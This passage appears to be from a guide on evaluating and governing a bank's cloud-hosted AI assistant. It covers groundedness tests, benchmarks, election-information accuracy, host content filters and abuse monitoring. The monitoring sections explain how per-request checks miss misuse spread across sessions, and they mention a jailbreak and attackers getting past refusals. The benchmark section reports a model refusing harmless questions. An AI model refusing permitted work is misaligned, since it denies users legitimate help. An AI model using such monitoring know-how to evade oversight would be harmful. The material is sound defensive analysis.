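Microsoft turned some of these measures into tools for customers. In May 2023 it announced prompt flow, which lets a customer try different instructions for a model and keep the version that scores best on measures such as groundedness. Amazon and Google later built their own tools, and the three hosts' scales differ. By 2025, a groundedness evaluator in Microsoft's Foundry rated a whole answer from 1 to 5. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored each reply separately for grounding and relevance, and blocked it if either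 score fell below the limit the customer set. Google Cloud's grounding check gave a score from 0 to 1 and cited the supplied facts that supported each claim.

A score of 4 out of 5 from Microsoft doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from Google. To compare assistants on two clouds, the bank should collect answers from both and score them all with the same tool.

### How a groundedness test works

A customer asks what it will cost to use a debit card on holiday, and the assistant replies with a long paragraph. The tester first splits the paragraph into claims that can each be right or wrong independently. For example, "Withdrawals abroad cost 2%, with a minimum of £2" contains two claims. Each claim has to keep its conditions. If the assistant wrote that students pay nothing once they register, dropping that condition would create a claim the assistant never made.

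Next, the tester checks whether each claim is supported by the passages that the bank's search supplied with the question. Searching the bank's whole document store would show whether any of the bank's documents support the claim, but not whether the model kept to the text it received.

A person or another model then judges whether the passages support each claim. A claim fails if the passages contradict it or don't mention it, but the bank should record the two cases separately. A contradiction suggests the model misread the text. If the passages don't mention the claim, the model may have invented it, or the search may have missed the relevant page.

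Finally, the tester divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. If the paragraph has 12 claims and the passages support 10 of them, its score is 10/12, or 0.83. If one of the 10 supported claims comes from the old fee schedule and is false, the score is still 0.83. The share of true claims could then be anywhere from 9/12 (0.75) to 11/12 (0.92), depending on how many of the two unsupported claims are true.

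The accuracy score also depends on how the tester combines results from many answers. Suppose 100 answers contain ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. The claim score is 95% wherever those 50 claims appear, but half the answers contain an unsupported claim if the 50 are spread across 50 answers, and only 5% do if they are all in five. The bank should report the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, because a customer who reads one wrong fee isn't helped by the nine correct claims around it.

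### When the judging model is wrong

Checking hundreds of long answers by hand can take days, so testers often use a language model as the judge. Two figures describe the judge's reliability: *sensitivity*, the share of ungrounded answers it flags, and *specificity*, the share of grounded answers it passes.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 12% of the assistant's answers as ungrounded. Some of the flagged answers are false alarms, and the judge has missed some ungrounded ones:

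observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

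Counting answers makes it easier to see why the rate falls. Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are ungrounded, and the judge flags 75 of them. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 907 grounded answers, so more than a third of the 120 flagged answers are grounded. If the bank blocked every flagged answer, it would withhold those 45, and 18 or 19 ungrounded answers would still reach customers.

The bank also has to allow for chance. If it tests 200 answers and the judge flags 24, the 95% margin of error on the observed 12% is about 4.5 percentage points:

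1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.045

The correction divides this margin by 0.75, which widens it to about 6 points. The true rate could be from roughly 3% to 15%. To get the margin down to 2 points, the bank would need about 1,800 answers.

Even that calculation assumes that the bank knows the judge's exact sensitivity and specificity. To estimate them, staff have to label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. In a random sample of 200, about 181 answers would be grounded, which is enough to estimate the specificity to within about three points. The corrected rate could still range from 5.6% with a specificity of 0.92 to 12.8% with a specificity of 0.98. If the specificity were only 0.88, false alarms alone could account for the whole 12%.

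Sensitivity is harder to estimate because the same sample would contain only about 19 ungrounded answers, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points. The bank could add errors to good answers and count how many the judge detects, but invented errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural ones. The bank should also use its own questions to test the judge, because a judge that does well on news articles may do badly on tables of fees or on questions in another language.

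### Public benchmarks of factual accuracy

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using a fixed set of questions with known answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from October 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. The grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the model has no search tool, the benchmark mostly measures recall of facts from training. The bank's assistant is supposed to take its facts from the bank's documents, so a good SimpleQA score is only weak evidence that its answers are accurate.

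FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, is closer to the bank's task. It gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as to summarise the document or answer a question about it. Models acting as judges first reject answers that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise avoid mistakes by writing almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports the remaining answers. The original version averaged the verdicts of three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in case a judge favoured models from its own company.

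Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, in November 2025. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for declining to answer. If one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, it scores 20. If another gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40, it scores 40 despite its lower accuracy. A bank would usually prefer the second model, because customers may act on a wrong answer but can call the bank if they get no answer.

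In all three benchmarks, the tester chooses the questions. The benchmarks that use documents also supply the right document with each question, whereas the bank's assistant has to find it before answering.

### Consistency over repeated tries

Most benchmark scores average a single try at each question, which can hide how often a model gets a question right one time and wrong the next. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, all from Google, tested 18 models for this inconsistency. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them.

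The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and at least three of four people had solved it. They then asked each model every question six times, without search or other tools.

From the six tries, the researchers calculated the chance that four tries drawn at random would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, the chance is:

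C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct tries, and C(6, 4) = 15 is the number of ways to choose any four of the six. A model that gets a question right in five of six tries has an ordinary accuracy of 83% on it, but the chance that four chosen tries are all correct is only 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies this chance across the four questions in a family, so it requires 16 correct answers in a row. If a model makes one mistake in the 24 tries on a family, its average accuracy is 96%, but its strict score is 33%.

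The figures for five of the models at their highest tested effort show how far the two kinds of score can diverge:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on four tries at one question | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
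| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but more than 29 points behind on the strict score. The gap is wider partly because small error rates add up over 16 tries. The strict score still matters because many of the bank's customers will ask the same question in different words. If the assistant gets a fee right 97% of the time and 1,000 customers ask about it, about 30 of them will get the wrong fee.

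On average, about half of the models' shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. The bank can find the first kind by asking each question once, but it needs repeated tries to find the second.

The bank also needs to test several wordings of each question. When one of the better models failed on a family of four related wordings, it usually failed on only one and answered the others correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same wording. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same wording, although they rarely failed the other three. If the bank finds a wording that confuses its assistant, switching to another developer's model may not help.

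Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so the results look worse than they would for a text-only assistant. On families of text questions, the nine best models had strict scores between 83% and 97%. But in 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. If the bank has an unusual overdraft rule, its assistant might describe the usual one instead.

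Accuracy also depends on a model's settings. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 2.5 points. A host that ignores the effort setting, as Azure once did with gpt-oss-120b, could make one product much less reliable and hardly affect another.

The percentages don't predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that models got wrong. On the original questions in the final set, single human answers were 90.8% correct, lower than the single-try scores of the best models. The people worked without calculators or other aids, and the researchers didn't test whether they would give the same answer repeatedly.

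The scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the requests, and Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures because the questions were harmless. If they had counted the refusals and the few answers that ran out of space as correct, the model's strict score would have been 67.4%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers against prepared references, which is easier than judging groundedness from long passages. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5.2 re-examine the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This check shows that Gemini rarely failed a good answer, but not how many bad answers it passed, since Claude looked only at the failures.

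### News answers from four assistants

Benchmarks test models under controlled conditions, but the public uses finished products, which add search, instructions and filters to the model. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists grade how four such products (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) answered questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, in 14 languages.

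ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* describes how journalists graded more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, or 81% if minor problems are included. The measured failure rate therefore depends heavily on how serious a problem must be to count.

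The EBU (2025) reported major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, much lower than the overall figure of 45%. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were more common, at 31%. The distinction between accuracy and sourcing is close to the one between truth and groundedness, since an assistant can report an event correctly and still link to an article that doesn't mention it.

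Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 35%.

The comparison between Copilot and ChatGPT is especially useful because Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. In the part of the study that covered the BBC's own news, the EBU found significant problems in around a third of the answers from each. The two differed more on sourcing, with problems in 15% of Copilot's answers and 24% of ChatGPT's, according to *AI Assistants Misstate Nearly Half of News Summaries, BBC/EBU Audit Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. With roughly 750 answers from each assistant, chance is unlikely to explain a nine-point gap.

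Microsoft and OpenAI used different search systems and instructions, and each chose how to display links. Any of these choices, or different versions of the models, could explain the gap. The study measured the complete products, so it can't separate these causes. To separate them, a tester would have to give both products the same passages or run the same model in both.

The assistants did better than in a similar test that the BBC had run on its own news and published in February 2025. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU made this comparison only for the BBC, since the other broadcasters hadn't taken part in the first round and their journalists may have graded differently. All of these figures are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models, so the figures are better evidence about how to test products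 than about how accurate today's assistants are.

### Voting information from seven services

A newer test, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered the American midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit's founder published interim results a week before the vote (Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). By then Dewey Digital, the firm that ran the test, had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. It took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they are closer to what voters type than most benchmark questions are.

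In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers also found that 5.9% of the answers could do harm, for example by making someone miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. The bank could likewise distinguish minor errors, such as getting a branch's postcode slightly wrong, from harmful ones, such as misstating the deadline for disputing a payment, which could cost a customer money.

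Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about a third of its answers to voting questions, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Copilot did worse than ChatGPT here, though it had fewer sourcing problems in the news study. The two results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things more than a year apart. But they show that how a product compares with one from its model supplier can depend on the task.

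When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the attempts ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Error rates alone would have hidden this difference, because a service that refuses more often has fewer chances to be wrong. Testers should therefore report how often a service fails to answer as well as how often its answers are wrong. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

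Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register. In less prominent contests, such as elections for judges, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide.

Anthropic had run its own test before the election. It wrote over 200 questions about candidates, dates and voting procedures, each in three versions, and recorded how often Claude searched the web before answering. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. Anthropic concluded that its users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information".

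The test supports a weaker conclusion, because a model that searches can still find an old page or misread a new one, as the bank's assistant does when it retrieves last year's fee schedule. Anthropic measured whether Claude took a sensible step, while Dewey Digital measured whether the answers were right. Using both measures helps locate the cause of a wrong answer. If Claude searches and still gives the wrong deadline, Anthropic should look at the pages it finds. If it doesn't search, the problem is how the model decides when to search.

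Results can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. In 2024, the news organisation Proof News asked the same Claude model the same question through Anthropic's chatbot and through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The answers differed, and each had its own faults. Some AI companies had dismissed Proof News's earlier findings because its journalists tested through APIs. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn what chatbot users see, because the developer may add instructions, search and safeguards to the chatbot that an API user has to set up.

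But a product maker such as the bank normally uses the API and passes the answers on to its own customers, so a test of the chatbot would be misleading for the bank. Researchers should state which interface and model version they tested and whether search was on, and should avoid applying the results to a product with a different set-up.

Even studies of the same subject in the same year can produce very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a test in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. In the voting study, 5.1% of all answers had a clear factual error.

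The two tests used different questions, services and standards for an error. Answer length could also affect the results. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with three claims has about a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with 12 claims has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.98¹²). Two assistants with the same accuracy per claim can therefore get very different scores if one writes longer answers. The bank should compare answers of similar length, or also report the error rate per claim.

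### What each company can measure

A developer such as OpenAI can measure what a model can recall from training, how often it declines to answer, and whether it follows a document when given the right one. The developer can repeat each question thousands of times at every effort setting and compare new versions with old ones. Hosts and customers could run many of the same tests, but starting from scratch would be wasteful for each of them. Developers would help them more by publishing scores for repeated tries as well as single ones.

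The host is in the best position to test the tools it sells. Microsoft has compared the labels from its safety evaluation tool with human judgements. A similar comparison for groundedness, with sensitivity and specificity for each language and document type, would let every customer correct its own results. Customers would still have to check a small sample, because their documents may be unusual. When the host also builds the product, as Microsoft does with Copilot, it also has to test the answers users see.

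Only the bank can establish whether its assistant's answers are true. It could start with 200 real customer questions and have staff who know the current fees write and date the reference answers, so that someone reviews them when a fee changes. It should ask each question several times and in several wordings. Repeated tries show how reliable an answer is, but the margin of error still depends mainly on how many different questions the bank asks. For every wrong answer, staff should record whether the right passage was in the document store, whether the search found it, and whether the model used it correctly.

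From those records, the bank could see why a model's benchmark score doesn't measure the accuracy of the bank's product. Suppose the store holds the current version of a document for 97% of questions, the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model reads a correct passage accurately 98% of the time. If the three are independent and any failure leads to a wrong answer, the assistant is right about 86% of the time (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.98). A model that never misread a passage would raise that to only 87%. Improving the search from 90% to 97% would raise it to 92% without changing the model or its benchmark score.

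## Filtering and monitoring after release

The bank chooses the questions it uses for testing, but after release anyone who can reach the assistant can ask it anything. Most customers will ask about fees, but one may try to provoke it into abusive replies, and a thief who steals the bank's access key could use the underlying model for something unrelated to banking. *Content filters* check each request and answer as it passes through the service and can block it. *Abuse monitoring* searches the traffic for signs of misuse, often afterwards and across many requests. The company that runs the model usually does most of this filtering and monitoring, and its staff may read some of what customers type.

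### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks the assistant about withdrawals abroad. The bank's software checks the customer's login, then sends the question to the host with a key or token that identifies the bank. The host checks that the bank has an account and permission to use the model, but it usually doesn't know who the customer is. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced a Microsoft tool that helps product makers spot potentially abusive users, but the bank would still have to work out who those users are.

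Some models require more than an ordinary account. Microsoft first offered GPT-6 Astra through a limited access programme. For Claude Mythos on Foundry, Anthropic requires tokens from Microsoft's identity system instead of API keys. The tokens typically expire after an hour, so a thief has less time to use a stolen one. Developers can also help decide who gets access. According to *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a thread on Google Cloud's community forum, Google used to pass details from customers' access requests to Anthropic for approval.

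An input filter checks the customer's question, the model writes a reply, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. Any further checks happen in the background. The company running the service may log the exchange. An automated system flags suspicious exchanges, a person may review them, and the company may then warn the account holder or restrict the account.

Human review is useful because serious misuse is rare. Suppose ten requests in a million are serious attempts at misuse, and the automated system flags 90% of those and 0.1% of harmless requests. It flags nine real attempts and about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than 99% of its flags are false alarms. If a host suspended accounts based on flags alone, most of the customers it suspended would be innocent.

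The table shows who does each step for a bank without any exemptions:

| Step | OpenAI models on Azure | Claude Fable on Foundry | Claude Fable on Bedrock | Claude Fable on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the account | Microsoft | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
| Run the model | Microsoft | Anthropic | AWS | Google |
| Filter requests and answers | Microsoft | Anthropic, plus any filter the bank adds | Presumably AWS, with Anthropic's classifiers | Presumably Google, with Anthropic's classifiers |
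| Store prompts and answers | Microsoft, for some flagged traffic | Anthropic, for all traffic | AWS, for all traffic | Google, for all traffic |
| Review flagged content | Microsoft | Anthropic | AWS | Google, and possibly Anthropic |
| Restrict access | Microsoft | Anthropic or Microsoft | AWS | Google |

### OpenAI models on Azure

Microsoft's standard filters check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate text as safe, low, medium or high severity. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the filters for text models block anything rated medium or above by default. Low severity includes prejudiced opinions and offensive stereotypes, so the bank may want a stricter setting for an assistant that speaks in its name.

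The four categories don't include fraud or cyberattacks, although OpenAI rated Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks as Critical. The bank depends on the model's own refusals, any further classifiers that Microsoft connects, and abuse monitoring to guard against both. The categories also don't cover a wrong fee, which the filter doesn't classify as harmful.

All customers can change the severity thresholds, but turning the filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or a place in an eligible programme can apply. But for Foundry's older portal, Microsoft describes a simple switch that turns filtering off for a single deployment. Microsoft also warns that filtering doesn't start automatically with every programming interface, so the bank should confirm that the filter is on before it opens the assistant to customers.

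Abuse monitoring is a separate system with its own exemption. Microsoft uses algorithms to look for repeated content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its rules. If the algorithms find any, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, AI models review the sample first without storing it, and Microsoft employees look at it if necessary. The employees need a manager's approval and can retrieve only exchanges that were flagged or form part of a suspicious pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too. Microsoft doesn't make the prompts or answers available to OpenAI.

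A customer with very sensitive data can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing content for human review, and the customer can confirm this by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false". Automated review may continue. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again or restrict the customer's access.

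Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately when an exemption removes human review. It tells exempt customers to be ready to answer its notices so that they can avoid an interruption. Microsoft may also apply stricter criteria to some advanced models, so an exemption the bank obtained for an older model may not carry over to Astra.

### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry and reviews the content that its own safety systems flag. According to Anthropic's current documentation, flagged content stays in Azure if a customer chooses the Azure-hosted version. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) had reported in July that it could leave Azure even under that option. Anthropic can still review flagged content held in Azure, and it stores other records, such as safety classifier scores and account identifiers, on its own systems outside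 Azure.

Customers have had trouble finding out what Anthropic keeps. Meyer (2026, *Clarification Need*) asked about this on Microsoft's support forum in April. A Microsoft moderator replied that no single document fully described it, warned customers not to assume that Anthropic kept nothing, and mentioned commercial agreements between the two companies that might contain further, unpublished terms.

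In May 2026, Microsoft told customers that Foundry had no built-in content filtering for Claude and that they should set up their own. This was before the Azure-hosted version became generally available, so a bank considering Claude should check whether it is still true. If it is, replacing an OpenAI model with Claude removes Microsoft's default filter for hate and violence, even if the bank changes no filter settings, and the bank has to connect that filter itself. Anthropic's own classifiers still check the traffic.

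Anthropic has stricter rules for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models and which include every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company requires all prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days, on every cloud, and has automated systems check them.

The rule can affect a bank's other uses of Claude. Microsoft advertises zero data retention for sensitive work with Claude on Foundry, under which Anthropic keeps no prompts or answers after a request. But Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention in an Azure subscription that can reach a Covered Model. A bank that wants Fable for programming and zero retention for customers' questions would need two subscriptions.

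The arrangement changes again when Microsoft builds the product. Customers of Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft tool for managing cloud systems, can choose Anthropic's models. Microsoft says that Anthropic then processes the data under Microsoft's direction and data protection terms.

### Bedrock and Google Cloud

AWS changed its rules for handling Bedrock customers' data at least twice in 2026. In April, it described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated. AWS didn't store prompts or answers, no person could read them, and developers could receive at most anonymised classifier statistics. When Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived in June, AWS required customers to agree to share their data with Anthropic before using either model. By November, AWS had dropped this requirement. It now stores Fable traffic itself for up to 30 days, reviews it where Anthropic's conditions require, and shares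 no content with Anthropic.

The bank has to opt in to this review before it can use Fable on Bedrock. If it has chosen zero retention, Bedrock rejects the request. Unlike on Foundry, opting in doesn't affect other models in the same account, such as Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS still stores nothing. An administrator can prevent anyone in the bank from opting in.

For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that its classifiers flag. It keeps this traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically. The exceptions are OpenAI's open-weight models, for which AWS lists no such storage.

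Google Cloud stores more data for the models it designates as "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and Mythos and the newer OpenAI models, including all versions of Astra. It keeps every prompt and answer from these models for up to 30 days, and its employees may assess flagged prompts. Before using these models, customers must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, in which they instruct Google to keep this data outside the customer's account, regardless of their earlier choices.

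The bank's choice of host therefore determines how much of its Astra traffic is stored. Google stores all of it, Amazon stores what its classifiers flag, and Microsoft stores some of what its monitoring flags. Google is also stricter with other companies' models than with its own. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review of their Gemini prompts, but these customers need a developer's approval to be exempt from the rules for Advanced AI, and only some developers offer it.

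It is unclear whether Anthropic sees Fable prompts from Google Cloud. Google Cloud tells customers they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5. But Anthropic wrote in July that the retained data stays in Google Cloud, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* refers customers to Google for the rules on data. Google's and Anthropic's statements could both be true if Anthropic's tools examine the data inside Google's systems. A bank that has promised its customers confidentiality needs a written answer from Google before it enables the model.

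### What a developer loses when it can't see prompts

If the developer never receives a customer's question about debt or illness, it can't leak the question, misuse it or be made to hand it to a court. But a single request often reveals little about the sender's purpose. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it will miss some of it. Anthropic also wants to detect stolen credentials and AI agents that behave destructively on their own.

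Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone preparing an attack, and an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary programmer to send each of the requests that person makes. After one request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 0.015%. After 20 requests, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the chance is 25%. After 30, it is about 95%. A system that assesses each request separately can't combine this evidence, so its estimate stays at about 0.015%. Real requests aren't independent, so the evidence would build up more slowly than in this example.

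The system could instead keep a running score for each account and delete the prompts. That would protect confidentiality better, but nobody could later reread the requests to check the score, or search them for a kind of attack that the developer discovered afterwards. The anonymised statistics that AWS could share in April have a similar limit. They might show Anthropic that flagged requests had doubled, but not whether attackers or an oversensitive classifier caused the increase.

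Developers also need evidence of ordinary failures. When serving faults made Claude worse in 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its engineers by limiting them to conversations that users had reported. On Azure, OpenAI has even less evidence, because Microsoft holds the prompts. If customers of Microsoft and Amazon notice the same fault in Astra, OpenAI can connect the two cases only if the hosts or the customers report both.

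The host can do much of the monitoring in the developer's place, as AWS now does for Fable. AWS already holds the data and gains nothing from reading more prompts than it has to. But its reviewers may know less about Claude's weaknesses than Anthropic's do, and they see only Bedrock's traffic. The arrangement works best if the developer supplies the classifiers and instructions, and the host reports the kinds of misuse it finds without sharing customers' text.

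### What regulated customers objected to

The June rule for Fable met immediate resistance. Securosis, a security research firm, quoted AWS's warning that data would leave AWS's "security boundary" once a customer opted in. Chris Farris, a researcher at the firm, argued that companies had valued Bedrock as a neutral intermediary between them and the developers. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic would become an additional processor of a regulated company's data, so the company would have to amend its data agreements and update its supplier list and records of processing.

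Even Microsoft objected as a customer, restricting its own use of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would store sensitive company data for at least 30 days, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Microsoft was selling Claude to other companies that month, so the dispute can't have been only a misunderstanding by inexperienced buyers.

European customers had a different complaint. InfoQ quoted a LinkedIn comment by an IT architect in cancer care, who wrote that his organisation used OpenAI's models on Azure because it needed a guarantee of processing within the EU. Claude on Foundry had no such option in July. Customers could send requests to an endpoint in Sweden, but the host could process them in another region. Stronger abuse monitoring or a shorter storage period would not meet these customers' need for processing within the EU.

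OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the storage objection with similar designs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If the systems detect a risk, OpenAI learns its type and severity but can't read the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share the evidence to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) noted that Anthropic still required business customers to accept 30 days of storage for Fable 5.

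Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 companies and an association whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Those banks wanted their own employees to review the flags because many are subject to rules about who may see legal advice or unpublished financial information.

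The two designs differ in who can act on a flag. OpenAI gets a signal and can restrict an account, but without seeing the text it may act on a false alarm and leave the customer to prove its innocence. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer. This works well if a thief has stolen the bank's key, since the bank wants to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does, but much less well if the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse. Anthropic limits that risk by choosing which customers are eligible, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic.

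Eligible customers can use Fable without having their traffic stored while Anthropic introduces the new system. On Bedrock, AWS allows this until 31 December 2026, after which it will again store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. A bank that relies on the exemption therefore needs its own storage ready by then, or has to accept storage by AWS.

### Reporting incidents between companies

Suppose a thief steals the bank's key and uses it to look for weaknesses in another company's network. The bank could notice a jump in its bill or strange entries in its logs. Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers keep at least 30 days of logs for this purpose. The company that monitors the traffic could detect the misuse from the content of the requests, which the bank may have no system to analyse.

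If AWS detects the problem, it emails the address on the bank's account and asks for an explanation. AWS may suspend access if nobody replies, so the bank could lose its assistant if the address belonged to a departed employee. The bank should first cancel the stolen key, which it can do faster than anyone else can establish what happened. It should then keep the logs, work out whether the thief saw any customers' data, and tell those customers itself, because neither AWS nor Anthropic knows who they are.

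AWS could help Anthropic learn from the incident without naming the bank. It could tell Anthropic which version of Claude the thief used, what kind of attack it was, when it happened, and whether the model refused. If the thief had found a way past the refusals, the report would be much more urgent, because the same weakness would exist on Foundry and Google Cloud. Anthropic would then have to fix the model or its classifiers and warn every host, since a fix on one cloud doesn't protect the others.

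Warnings about faulty answers should go in the opposite direction, from the developer through the host to the customer. If Anthropic finds that one version of Claude misreads tables, it can warn the hosts, but only the bank knows whether its fee schedules are in tables. The host therefore has to pass the warning on to customers, with the affected version and dates, so that the bank can find and correct the wrong replies.

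The procedure for child sexual abuse material is more fixed. AWS may block an image, review it and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. It also reminds customers that they may have their own legal duties. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review and reporting, even for customers with zero data retention. Other incidents may also require reports to the authorities, depending on the law and each company's role.

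### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Sometimes the only remedy is to withdraw the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" shouldn't lead to the recall of a product with so many users. Its other models remained available. The two models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

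The breadth of the withdrawal makes sense given how hosts identify their customers. Microsoft knew which company held a Foundry account and, according to Microsoft, required a billing account in a country where Anthropic sold its models. Microsoft could not tell from this the nationality of a company's employee using the model, let alone that of a bank's customer typing into an assistant. To keep serving only Americans, Anthropic and the hosts would have had to check every user's nationality, and every product maker would have had to build that check into its application.

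Virtualization Review doesn't describe what each cloud did, but the hosting arrangements suggest who had to act. Anthropic operated Claude on Foundry, so it could refuse requests there itself, and Microsoft only had to deal with the catalogue and its customers. On Bedrock, Anthropic can't enter the accounts where AWS runs its models, so AWS would have had to block the requests. Google would probably have had to do the same for the version it manages. A developer's compliance with an order can therefore depend on how quickly its hosts respond, and their contracts should let the developer demand a shutdown at any hour.

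During the withdrawal, a bank whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost the assistant for nearly three weeks unless it could switch to another model. Anthropic offers a setting on its own platform that automatically moves requests to a substitute, but doesn't support it on Foundry, where customers have to write the switch into their own software. The bank would also need to have tested the substitute beforehand on its own questions, with the filters it planned to use, because another model may make different mistakes about the bank's fees.

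## Laws, standards and contracts that assign evaluation duties

AI laws place most evaluation duties on the company that trained the model and very few on a company that only hosts it. Contracts leave much of the remaining testing to the customer. A bank that tests a substitute model before it needs one does so mainly to protect itself.

### Developers, builders and users under EU law

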